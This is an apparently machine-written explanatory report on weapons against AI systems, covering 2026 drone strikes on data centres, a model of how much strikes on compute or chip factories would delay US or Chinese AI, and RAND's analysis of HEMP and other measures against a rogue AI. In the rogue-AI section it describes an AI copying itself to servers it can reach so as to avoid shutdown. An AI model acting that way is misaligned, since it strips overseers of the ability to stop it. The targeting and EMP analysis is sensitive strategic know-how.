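# Weapons against AI systems and the arms race in AI defence

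## What a weapon against AI would have to destroy

A weapon against AI is anything used to disable or destroy an advanced artificial intelligence system. This includes ordinary bombs and missiles aimed at data centres, electromagnetic pulses, power and network cuts, tampering with training data, and AI programs that would find and attack other AI programs. Some of these weapons are in service (data centres came under attack in 2026), while others exist only as ideas in policy papers.

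Interest in weapons against AI systems comes from several largely unrelated worries. A government may fear that a rival state will gain a decisive lead in AI. AI safety researchers fear a loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Armies have to deal with drones that use AI to navigate and find targets. These worries increase demand for AI defence technology, meaning systems meant to protect against hostile or uncontrolled AI, whether or not they use AI themselves. Such systems tend to provoke a response. For example, a state that can wreck a competitor's data centres gives that competitor a reason to bury them, build the same weapon, or develop AI faster. Whether a given weapon would work depends on what an AI system consists of and which parts of it an attacker can reach.

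### The parts of an AI system

A trained AI model is a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and it does nothing until a computer runs it. The relevant computers use specialised chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), and the computing power they supply is called compute. Large developers keep these chips in data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings close together that share an owner or operator and contain hardware specialised for AI.

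OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, one of the biggest AI data centres, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, cover an area larger than 450 football pitches and cost $32 billion, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the machine that trained GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. An attacker who destroyed the chips there would stop whatever they were computing, and the owner would have to buy and install new ones. Destroying only the building would do less lasting damage because the owner could move the surviving chips, but only to another building that already had a large power supply and a cooling plant.

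A loss of power stops every computation on the site at once but does little lasting harm, because the files on disk are still there when the power returns. Epoch AI notes that data centres keep backup generators, usually diesel, so losing the grid need not stop a site straight away. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the chips take only about 40 per cent of the electricity, while the rest goes to servers, networking, cooling and other infrastructure. The chips run so hot that they have to slow down or shut off without cooling, so a site that loses its cooling soon becomes idle even if it still has full power.

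Network links connect a model to its users. If these links fail, the model can keep running, but nobody can reach it. Other links connect the chips inside the building to one another, and training a large model depends on them. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), which describes a method for spreading the training of very large models over many chips, gives the link speeds for one training machine. Each chip exchanges data at 900 gigabytes per second within its group of 72, and at a nominal 100 gigabytes per second with chips in other groups. Even the slower rate is 800 times that of a one-gigabit internet line.

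The loss of staff takes the longest to show. A model keeps answering questions at first after its engineers leave, but repairs stop, and so does most of the work on the next model.

### Training, running and copying

Training produces a model's weights by adjusting them repeatedly using a huge body of data. Running the model means using the finished weights to answer a question or steer a machine. Training and running place very different demands on hardware, so a weapon that would cripple one may barely affect the other.

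According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of the two models took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips (a common data-centre chip made by Nvidia). A single chip would have needed about 240 years. The finished model can run on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Its weights take up 60.8 gibibytes, which a one-gigabit line could transfer in about nine minutes. This is a small model by the standards of 2026, and the leading ones need more chips to run, but copying their weights is still far easier than repeating their training.

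Destroying hardware does not destroy weights that someone has already copied elsewhere. OpenAI has published some models for anyone to download, and acknowledges that it cannot revoke access after release. Bombing OpenAI's own data centres would leave the downloaded copies intact.

The same problem arises, in a milder form, while a model is still in training. Developers periodically save checkpoints, which hold the current weights and the other values needed to resume training. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* describes a system in which each piece of a checkpoint records its place in the whole, so that engineers can reload the checkpoint on a different arrangement of chips. If a developer keeps a recent checkpoint at a second site, an attack on the first loses it only the work since that save and the time it takes to find other chips. If all the checkpoints were in the building that was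 attacked, the developer loses the whole run. An attacker will often not know whether there is a recent checkpoint elsewhere.

### A rival's project, a rogue AI and a guided weapon

A rival state's AI project is the most conventional of the possible targets because it has an owner, a budget and known addresses. Epoch AI finds large data centres from company announcements, permits and satellite pictures, and an intelligence service can presumably do better. It is harder to tell which data centre is running a particular training run because, as Epoch AI points out, a site may run many workloads at once or have several users.

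Most AI chips are outside the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counts 13 large American data centres that together held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, out of roughly 15 million delivered worldwide. Destroying all 13 would have left about 85 per cent of the world's AI chips working. The damage to training would probably have been greater than this share suggests, because one large, tightly connected site is more useful for training than the same chips spread across a hundred small ones. The remaining chips would still have been plenty for running existing models.

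An attack on a rival's project would nearly always be a preventive strike, meant to stop a threat that may arise later. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor is the standard example. A pre-emptive attack, such as Israel's on Egypt in 1967, responds to an assault the attacker believes is imminent. The project is also likely to be dual use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military purposes, or both defensive and offensive ones. The same chips might train a military model one day and process hospital records the next. The project's owner, however, can bargain, back down or retaliate. The proposal known as MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) relies on this, since under it states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

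A rogue AI may have no owner who could give in. This report uses the definition in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, an American policy research organisation. The paper defines a loss of control as an event in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that their developers or users did not intend, and a rogue AI as a system responsible for such an event. A system can meet this definition without malice or great intelligence. For example, a simple program that keeps running on one forgotten server after its operators have lost the means to stop it would qualify, though unplugging the server would stop it.

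A rogue AI would be hard to destroy once it had spread. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI trying to avoid shutdown would copy itself to whatever servers it could reach. Those servers would belong to people who had no part in the matter and might not know the AI was there. Each complete copy of the weights is a complete model, so an attack that destroyed 99 of 100 copies would leave the same AI running on fewer computers. Scattered machines connected by ordinary internet links could run copies of the AI, but they would be poorly suited to training a larger successor.

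An AI-guided weapon such as a drone can carry everything it needs on board, because the chip and the model's weights can both be small. OpenAI's smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, about what a decent laptop has, and the software that recognises a vehicle from the air can be smaller still. The defender can usually see or hear the drone and has seconds or minutes to deal with it. The defender only has to stop that drone from arriving, even though copies of the model remain in every other drone of the same type and on the manufacturer's computers.

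### Delay, disruption, containment and eradication

A weapon can hit its target and still fail because it can't produce the result the attacker needs. "Stopping an AI" may mean any of four things.

A missile strike on the hall where a model is being trained delays the project, but it does not destroy the model if a checkpoint survives in another city. How much the delay matters depends on how fast everyone else is moving. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that trend held, then ten months after the world's largest site was destroyed, somebody would have one with twice its capacity.

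Disruption is a temporary stop or loss of quality from which the system recovers. For example, if a power cut takes down a data centre that serves a chatbot, users might lose access for an afternoon. The company's next model, which is being trained elsewhere, still comes out on schedule, so the power cut causes disruption but no delay.

Containment leaves the AI running but keeps it from spreading or acting beyond the machines it already occupies. Vermeer expects that shutting down internet routing would at most "contain, but not eradicate" a rogue AI. People would still have to remove it from each machine and organise that work without the internet.

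Eradication means leaving no working copy and no backup from which anyone could restore one. It is the strongest of the four against a rogue AI, but it can achieve almost nothing against a rival's project. If a saboteur had erased every copy of gpt-oss-120b the week before its release, a developer that still had its data, its code and 10,000 H100 chips could have repeated the 2.1 million chip-hours of training in about nine days.

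A state that fears its rival's progress wants to delay it by months or years. Soldiers under attack from a drone need to disrupt it only briefly, as long as they do so before it strikes. Disrupting a rogue AI that has copied itself widely might even make things worse. Vermeer raises the possibility that after a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground, the AI could recover from backups while people would have lost the computers, communications and power they need to fight it.

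### What RAND examined and what it left out

Vermeer's paper, which RAND published in November 2025, is a careful attempt to compare weapons against a rogue AI. It deliberately considers only the most extreme incidents, in which the AI has spread around the world or is likely to, and someone has established that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the United States government. Vermeer supposes that such an AI might have close ties to key systems, goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. Losing its human staff would not hurt an AI with that last ability.

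He then chose three options because they could conceivably have global reach and the United States could carry them out quickly and alone: HEMP, a global shutdown of the internet, and specialised AI tools. The tools include hunter/killer AI, a proposed program that would find a rogue AI on the computers it occupies and remove it.

Vermeer's criteria excluded several options. He set aside strikes on power or computing infrastructure, and high-power microwave weapons, which disrupt or damage electronics at short range, after an "initial, cursory examination" suggested that they would be hard to extend to the whole world. He also left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. He describes the local and non-technical measures as probably critical to an overall strategy, and he did not conclude that any of the excluded options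 would fail. Where the authorities can identify specific targets, he writes, cutting power to a cluster of data centres might well be preferable to a nuclear burst overhead.

His doubts about whether any of the three chosen options would work reliably are therefore about a rogue AI that has spread worldwide or soon will. They may not apply to the same weapons used against a rival's data centre, or against a rogue AI still in one building.

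## Bombing data centres

Drones attacked data centres in at least four countries in 2026, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Ukraine and Russia. Stokel-Walker, in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the Ukrainian translation of a Scientific American article, quotes Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox, who would call 2026 the first year in which drone strikes that destroy data centres became commonplace. The attacks mostly interrupted ordinary cloud computing, which companies rent over the internet to run their websites, payments and records. They are still the best available evidence of what happens when someone bombs the kind of building where developers train AI. Nobody has yet bombed a leading American or Chinese AI project, so there are only models of such an attack.

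### Iranian attacks on Amazon

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel opened their war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Two of the sites were in the UAE. Debris from a downed drone damaged the third, in Bahrain, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the attack as a response to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign.

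Retaliation explains the timing but not the choice of target. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets in the Gulf, on the same list as the defence contractors Boeing and GE and the software firm Palantir. This suggests that Iran saw American technology companies as part of the American war effort, not that it was trying to slow the development of AI.

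Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out the fires. It told customers to move their data to other regions. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that in April Iranian drones again struck Amazon's sites in Bahrain and interrupted service there.

Recovery has been slow even for Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world. *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported in mid-September that one damaged site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and that Amazon had given no date for completing repairs. The next day, Amazon said it had been "unable to restore access to the resources and data" that existed only at two of the sites. Most customers had still resumed work in other regions, using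 backups or data they could still reach.

Amazon described losing customers' data and services, not a model in training. The larger effect on AI may come through investment. In May 2025 the UAE had announced plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre complex, with OpenAI as the first tenant, eventually using about one gigawatt. Iran threatened to strike the $30 billion Stargate data centre there but never did. By mid-September OpenAI still had not signed a lease, and the UAE was reportedly revising its plan for the campus. Other things may have delayed the lease, but if the campus does shrink because of the war, the Gulf will probably have lost more AI capacity to Iran's threat than to the drones.

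In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if the fighting resumed. Connor Martin points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that customers may want a promise that the disruption will not happen again, which neither Amazon nor the other American cloud companies in the region can reasonably give. Insurance has also become more expensive.

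### Russia and Ukraine

Russia struck several Ukrainian data centres in September 2026. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), from the Russian technology news site CNews, lists the attacks and the reason Russia's defence ministry gave for each. According to the ministry, one site processed intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces, another exchanged internet traffic for Ukraine's defence ministry, and others supplied the army with fast connections. These claims come from one side in the war. Some of the sites belonged to commercial telecoms companies. A series of internet and hosting providers had trouble serving their customers after a strike at the end of the month on the mobile operator Kyivstar and a telecommunications centre.

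Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine* relays another communiqué, in which the ministry listed a data centre's server rooms among its infrastructure targets, along with an oil refinery, electrical substations and a locomotive. The stated aim was to disrupt logistics and communications.

Ukraine retaliated in the second week of October with a drone strike that caused a major outage at a data centre in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, often described as Russia's Google. A second Yandex site, in Kaluga, came under attack within two days. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that the Kaluga site has a capacity of 63 megawatts and covers 1.4 million square feet, and that Russian state media admitted several of its modules were completely out of service. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports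 an attack on a third site, in Vladimir.

People across Russia had difficulty sending emails, making payments and using navigation apps. President Zelenskyy suggested that the strikes had also reduced bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this.

The Yandex strikes were more relevant to AI than the Iranian ones had been. Two of the three sites handled both everyday cloud services and AI work, and Yandex kept its three supercomputers at the sites that Ukraine struck. The supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. Russia cannot easily buy more because it has lacked access to advanced chips since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Martin therefore expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further, but to have almost no effect on the worldwide race, because Russia was already far behind. A university with ties to the Kremlin had estimated that the country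 could be trailing the two leaders, America and China, by three to five years.

A few days later Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. A site under construction has few users to cut off, so the harm comes from the delay and from damage to any equipment already installed. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) presented this as a strike against Russian AI, and Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) described the October campaign in a similar way. That may be a fair description of the effect, but Martin says the Yandex strikes were retaliation for Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centres, and an attacker who only wanted to disrupt Russian daily life would have had good reason to choose the same buildings.

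In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reported that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had added to the troubles of an industry already short of chips and electricity. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* reported that Russian companies had begun looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, but the outlet is backed by the Ukrainian government and has an interest in showing that the strikes worked. On the night of 2 December, Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro. The defence ministry said that Ukraine's army had used it to process intelligence and satellite pictures. The extent of the damage was not clear at first.

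### Why data centres are easy to hit

Data centres have typically covered about 100,000 square feet, somewhat more than a football pitch. The Kaluga site is 14 times that size, and the original plan for the UAE campus covered ten square miles. Sites that large are hard to surround with air defences, and an attacker does not need to be very accurate to hit some part of one.

The owner of a data centre cannot move it out of danger. Martin contrasts data centres with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026. Most data centres are above ground and hard to conceal, and their need for a great deal of electricity, cooling and fast network connections limits where they can be built. An enemy who has found one can take months to plan the attack.

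A strike can also stop a data centre's computing without hitting the chips, by damaging the power or cooling systems they depend on. Mint's *Decoded* points out that repairs to these systems may take a long time when the parts are expensive or hard to get.

Builders had prepared data centres for dangers other than bombing, with guards, cameras, fire suppression and reserve power. Martin told Stokel-Walker that most of the industry's security standards deal with restricting physical access. Fences and diesel generators protect against burglars and grid failures, but they do not stop a drone, which may hit the generator itself. Owners can shield the most exposed equipment, and have begun to consider it.

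If armies come to depend on AI, enemies will have more reason to attack data centres. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) considers a future in which states build agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) into their armed forces. An enemy could then plausibly target the clusters of data centres that train and run these systems, much as Cold War planners listed the other side's airfields and missile silos as targets. The paper adds that some attacks might target the economy instead, since the same AI could be doing research on materials or biochemistry.

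### What backups save

MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, lost its data centre in Kyiv to a Russian strike on 23 September. Only about one in twenty of its clients were affected, because the company had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to take over if Russia attacked.

Amazon groups its data centres into regions, each divided into availability zones of one or more data centres. A customer can spread its work over several zones so that a fire or power failure in one does not stop it. The Iranian strikes damaged several zones in the same part of the world at once, and Amazon admitted that the arrangement could not withstand this. Customers with a copy of their data in another region could start again there, but those whose only copy was at the wrecked sites lost it.

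An AI developer can protect its weights and checkpoints in the same way, and storing a second copy abroad costs very little compared with training.

Spare computing power is much harder to arrange. MiroHost needed ordinary servers, which many companies rent out. A developer that loses a site like Stargate Abilene needs another with a comparable number of closely connected chips, and nobody leaves such a site idle. The developer would have to take chips from other work, for example by serving fewer customers, or wait for new chips. The delay to its next model therefore depends on how quickly it can replace the lost chips.

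### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

One published model estimates how long strikes on compute would delay the United States or China on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. It starts from the amount of computing needed to train such a system, measured in effective compute, which counts better software as though it were more hardware. If a new training method halves the computation needed for the same result, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. The model uses two milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence.

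The second input is a forecast of how much compute each country will have. It takes global growth from a projection by the forecaster Romeo Dean, and much of the detail about how chips are divided between countries and sites from Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's compute. The modeller lowers this to 9 per cent by the date of the strike, assuming that by then the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and the remote use of chips abroad.

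A third part of the model, also from the AI Futures Project, estimates software progress from compute. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that design and carry out experiments themselves. The modeller then removes some of a country's compute, reruns the forecast, and measures the delay as how much later the country reaches the milestone.

Minimal strikes, the least aggressive in the model, hit either a country's largest data centres or the chip supply chain, but not both. Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute would mean hitting a few dozen sites, and would delay superintelligence very little because chip production grows every year.

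A simplified example, using illustrative numbers rather than results from the model, shows how quickly the damage fades. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and expects to triple this every year. An attacker destroys 90 units but leaves the supply of new chips untouched.

| Time after the strike | Planned compute | Actual compute | Share missing | Lag behind the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
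| At once | 100 | 10 | 90% | about 2.1 years |
| One year | 300 | 210 | 30% | about 4 months |
| Two years | 900 | 810 | 10% | about 5 weeks |

The country never gets the 90 units back, but they become a smaller share of its planned total as that total grows. If *m* is the missing share of the planned total, the country's lag behind its plan is −log(1 − *m*) / log 3 years. Right after the strike, it has as much compute as it had 2.1 years earlier. It regains its old total of 100 units in about seven months.

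This example deals only with compute. The delay to an AI project could be shorter, because its researchers keep improving the software, or longer if the strike ruins a training run at a critical moment.

### Attacking chip factories

The other minimal strike in the model targets the factories, no more than about ten, that make the most advanced chips or do the specialised packaging that AI chips require. Destroying them would probably remove more than 90 per cent of future compute for years, even if the attacker spared memory manufacturers and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. The modeller also considers a narrower attack on two companies, TSMC of Taiwan and SMIC of China, which would limit the conflict to the United States, Taiwan and China and still hold back the entire supply. The longest delay from attacking the supply chain is nearly ten times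 the longest delay from attacking data centres alone.

The damage from bombing a chip factory also grows over time rather than shrinking. Suppose the country in the example keeps all its 100 units but receives no new chips for two years. On the day of the attack it has lost nothing. After one year it has 100 units instead of the 300 it had planned, and is one year behind. After two years it is two years behind. A state that believes its rival is weeks away from superintelligence would therefore gain almost nothing from bombing a factory.

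An attack on factories therefore has to come early, while countries have installed few of the chips they will need. But at that point there is little evidence that anyone is about to build superintelligence, so a government would have to start a war based on a forecast. According to the model, the value of such an attack levels off at about the time when powerful AI systems provide that evidence, and by then the rival has most of the chips it needs.

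China would also seriously damage its own AI industry if it attacked the American supply chain. It relies on American-designed chips, some of which it smuggles in, and TSMC makes many of them.

### Larger attacks

The medium scenario combines the two minimal strikes. This does not increase the peak delay much, but the attack stays effective for longer because a country that has lost most of its installed chips depends more on new ones, and the attacker has destroyed the factories that would have made them.

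In the maximal scenario, the attacker destroys 90 per cent of the defender's compute, then 90 per cent of whatever comes into service each month, indefinitely. If the loss of the factories has already cut new supply to a tenth, only about one in a hundred of the chips originally planned would reach a researcher and survive. This delays AI much more than a single attack does, since each lost chip harms research more when few are left. It would also mean bombing another country every month for years, and it is hard to see how the two sides would negotiate a peace meanwhile.

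Strikes on compute would cause an estimated overall delay of roughly one to five years, depending heavily on timing. In scenarios where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay never exceeded three years, because software was by then improving very quickly.

The defender can also win back much of that time by pooling its surviving compute. In the model, the government gives 90 per cent of the remaining chips, and of all new ones, to the country's leading AI company, which uses them only for AI research and development. This almost cancels the effect of the medium strike. After a light attack on the supply chain, it can leave the leading company with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

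A rough calculation shows how an attack could leave the leading company with more compute for research. If the company has 25 per cent of the country's compute (an illustrative figure) and uses 37 per cent of that to serve customers, as the model initially assumes, it has about 16 per cent of national compute left for research. An enemy then destroys 80 per cent of the country's chips, and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the rest. The company now has 18 per cent of the original total and uses all of it for research. The increase comes from compute that would otherwise have run services such as other organisations' chatbots, weather forecasts and drug research.

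This probably makes pooling look a little easier than it is, since chips scattered over many small sites are poorly suited to a large training run. They would still be good enough for many experiments and for running AI systems that help with research.

### What the estimates depend on

The most important assumption is that the defender keeps buying chips and building data centres as planned, whatever the cost. The modeller accepts that bombing would scare off private investors and insurers, and that the government would have to decide whether to pay in their place. Experience in the Gulf partly supports this worry, since neither OpenAI nor the UAE has gone ahead there as planned. But the comparison is not close, because OpenAI can build elsewhere, while a government that thinks it is in a race for its survival may pay for almost anything.

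Losses last longer in countries that struggle to get new chips, such as Russia. If a country's compute supply hardly grows, a strike that destroys 90 per cent of it leaves the country close to 90 per cent short a year later, rather than 30 per cent short as in the example. Bombing data centres therefore does more lasting harm to countries that are already far behind than to the two that might build superintelligence first.

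The estimates also depend on software progress continuing on whatever hardware survives. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives a reason to think such progress might matter even more over time. Better algorithms, better chips and methods of training across many locations would eventually let developers go beyond today's frontier without big data centres, and missiles would have no obvious target. But if researchers need enormous experiments to find each improvement, losing compute would also slow software progress, and the delays estimated by the model would be too short.

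The model estimates what happens after a given share of compute is destroyed, but not how many missiles or drones that would take. A large site may have several separate halls, and an attacker would have to hit each one. The modeller expects a serious attack to involve several dozen targets on the rival's mainland and in the supply chain. Such an attack would be extremely difficult for the United States to carry out against China, and harder still for China to carry out against the United States, because China would have more sites to hit and has less ability to fight far from home.

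Both countries also have nuclear weapons, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises as an obstacle to striking data centres at all. Ukraine struck a nuclear power's data centres in October 2026, but it was already at war with that power and was responding to similar attacks. A first strike on the American or Chinese mainland in peacetime would be a much bigger step, even leaving aside whether it was legal. The model leaves out the war that might follow, which could delay AI for far longer than the loss of chips would and could set back nearly everything else too.

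Finally, the years gained may not be worth much. An attacker might want time for researchers to work out how to make superintelligence safe, or for governments to agree on limits. But after an attack, the defender would be more likely to move its projects into protected sites under military control and focus on AI that could prevent the next strike. It may also be less inclined to treat its attacker gently if it wins the race anyway.

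## Electromagnetic pulse and microwave weapons

An electromagnetic pulse looks attractive against a rogue AI that has spread because, unlike a bomb, it reaches all the electronics in its line of sight, including machines the attacker has not located. Only a high-altitude nuclear explosion could produce a pulse that covers a continent. High-power microwave weapons, which several armies are testing, need no nuclear explosion but reach about a kilometre.

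### How a nuclear explosion makes a pulse

Most of what Vermeer writes about HEMP is based on *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a study for the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It describes a bomb exploding more than about 30 km up, where there is almost no air. About a thousandth of the bomb's energy leaves as gamma rays, in an expanding shell a few metres thick. Between 40 and 20 km above the ground, the gamma rays run into enough air to knock electrons off its molecules. The Earth's magnetic field turns these electrons sideways. Together they form an electric current, which gives off a radio wave, as the current in a transmitter's aerial does. The wave and the gamma rays both travel at the speed of light, so the wave gains strength from each layer of air that the gamma rays pass through. The wave that reaches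 the ground is the E1 pulse.

The loose electrons also limit E1, because they make the air conduct electricity, which shorts out the field as it builds. The peak therefore levels off, and a bigger bomb barely raises it. The usual benchmark is a peak of 50,000 volts per metre (V/m). The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the American power industry, gives the same peak for the worst location on the ground, with a rise time of 2.5 billionths of a second (EPRI, 2019). The pulse is over within about a microsecond. People below would feel no blast and receive no dangerous radiation.

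E2 comes from gamma rays that have scattered once and from gamma rays that the bomb's neutrons produce in the air. It is about 500 times weaker than E1 and resembles a nearby lightning strike. EPRI expects it to have no effect on the transmission system, but Savage and colleagues warn that the combined effect of successive pulses is hard to predict.

E3 is the slowest and longest part of the pulse. The explosion and its rising cloud of hot debris distort the Earth's magnetic field, much as a severe solar storm does, producing an electric field of tens of volts per kilometre at the ground. According to a study for EPRI by Horton, Schenkman and Greenwood, E3 drives slow currents along transmission lines and through transformers connected to the ground. The transformers' iron cores saturate, meaning they cannot be magnetised any further. The transformers then heat up and draw extra reactive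 power, which the grid needs to maintain its voltage, so the voltage can collapse.

A field of 20 volts per kilometre would put 2,000 volts across a 100 km power line, but only 0.0002 volts across a centimetre of wiring. E3 therefore endangers the grid but not chips, although they may lose power. E1 can damage chips, and it can also harm the grid because substations are full of electronics.

### From the field to the chip

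E1 mostly does its damage through the voltage it creates in wires and other conductors. For a short conductor lined up with the field, the voltage is roughly the field strength multiplied by the length:

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

Vermeer gives this figure for a 1 cm conductor and considers it enough to destroy small components in many devices. Chips normally run on a few volts. A 10 cm wire would pick up about 5,000 volts, and longer cables would pick up more. However, Savage and colleagues find that the voltage from E1 increases little beyond a line length of about a kilometre.

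A surge may only disrupt a computer until it restarts, or it may permanently burn out a part. A running computer is more at risk than one that is switched off, because the pulse can create a short circuit that lets the computer's own power supply do the damage. The damage may also stay hidden. For example, a ruined safety device that operates only during a fault may go unnoticed until the next fault.

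Buildings weaken the field. Engineers measure shielding in decibels (dB), and a shield of *d* dB divides the field strength by 10^(*d*/20). According to Vermeer, a windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 dB, which is a tenfold reduction. This would reduce the 500 volts on the 1 cm conductor to 50, still well above a chip's normal voltage. Most modern electronics have some protection against static electricity, which would help.

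Few buildings would face the full 50,000 V/m. In an example from Savage and colleagues, the peak field averages about a tenth of the maximum across the whole exposed area. At an average location, the 1 cm conductor inside the metal building would therefore pick up around 5 volts for a fraction of a microsecond, which would probably have no lasting effect.

Cables can bypass the shielding. A power line outside the building is exposed to the full field and carries the surge indoors unless something at the wall blocks it. Metal-free optical fibre carries no surge, so a data centre's long-distance data links are less of a problem than its grid connection.

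### How many bursts it would take

E1 reaches everything within line of sight of the explosion, out to the horizon. In the same example, with a burst at 75 km, the horizon is 973 km away and the pulse covers almost 3 million square kilometres. A higher burst would cover more ground with a weaker field. Vermeer estimates from the study's maps that only about 100,000 square kilometres per burst would receive more than 75 per cent of the peak field.

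The contiguous United States has an area of about 8 million square kilometres:

8,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80 bursts

Vermeer gives a range of roughly 50 to 100, since the size of the strong patch is only an estimate. The upper end is probably more realistic, because even perfectly round patches must overlap to leave no gaps. The most efficient arrangement needs about a fifth more patches than a count that ignores overlap, which brings the total to 97.

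He also considers an attack on a tenth of the world's land:

150,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 bursts

This assumes that the AI's hardware is all in that tenth. To cover all land at the same strength would take 1,500.

The attacker could not set off all the bursts together. Each one ionises the air, which would weaken the next pulse, so the attacker would have to wait for the atmosphere to recover. Vermeer says the length of this wait is unknown. An AI that survived the first bursts would have at least that long to respond.

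The weak outer parts of the pulses would also overlap heavily. If there were one burst for every 100,000 square kilometres, and each was in sight of 3 million square kilometres, a town in the middle of the country would be in sight of about 30 explosions. It would get one strong pulse and many weaker ones.

### Would the pulse do enough damage?

Vermeer argues that HEMP could work against a rogue AI only if four assumptions hold. The pulse must damage enough of the electronics the AI depends on, there must be enough suitable weapons, the AI must suffer more than the people fighting it, and other nuclear powers must not retaliate. He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four hold.

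The only direct evidence about damage comes from 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union both set off nuclear weapons at high altitude. The American test Starfish, a 1.4-megaton explosion 400 km above the Pacific, set off burglar alarms and air-raid sirens in Hawaii, about 1,400 km away. It also put out some street lights, disabled a microwave telephone link, and damaged a radio transmitter that was part of an experiment. Later calculations suggested that the pulse had sent about 140 amps through the strings of street lights that failed. These strings normally carried 6.6 amps and could probably withstand about 14.

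The Soviet tests took place over land, so they were a better guide to what a pulse does to a country. Two communication lines failed, one of them buried and more than 600 km from the point below the explosion. Some power lines fell after their insulators broke. Diesel generators, the usual backup at data centres, also failed.

These tests are a poor guide to what would happen to a modern data centre. Hawaii in 1962 relied on vacuum tubes and bulky mechanical switches, and Savage and colleagues expect today's electronics to be more vulnerable. But the failures were scattered, and many involved long cables. There are also few good measurements of the pulse. According to Mobility Engineering's *Nominal High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Waveforms*, scientists had no adequate theory of the pulse, had trouble keeping the signal within the range of their instruments, and could not try again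 after atmospheric testing ended.

In April 2019, EPRI released a three-year study of how HEMP would affect the American transmission system, based on scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory and extensive laboratory tests. Much of the testing was on digital protective relays, small computers that detect faults on the grid and switch off the affected line. Transformer Technology's *EPRI report reveals existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* (2019) reports that the relays generally survived direct exposure to E1, but that surges through attached cables could damage or disrupt transmission electronics. EPRI found little risk to large transformers.

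If servers behave like these relays, which nobody seems to have shown, E1 would be more likely to knock out a data centre's power and cooling controls than the AI chips in its racks. That would take the site offline but probably leave its files intact.

EPRI found that a burst could black out a large region. An earlier EPRI study of E3 alone estimated that voltage could collapse across several states or more, though the whole national grid did not collapse in any scenario. According to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, the 2019 results did not support warnings of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years.

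Some specialists think this is too optimistic. In OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), participants in the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force praised the relay tests but disputed the study's method and conclusions, and warned that policymakers who relied on it would leave the grid without effective protection. More than 60 American utilities, which have an interest in avoiding expensive hardening, supported the research. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, EPRI's Randy Horton cautioned that the institute had studied only the transmission system, whereas a real pulse "would hit everything".

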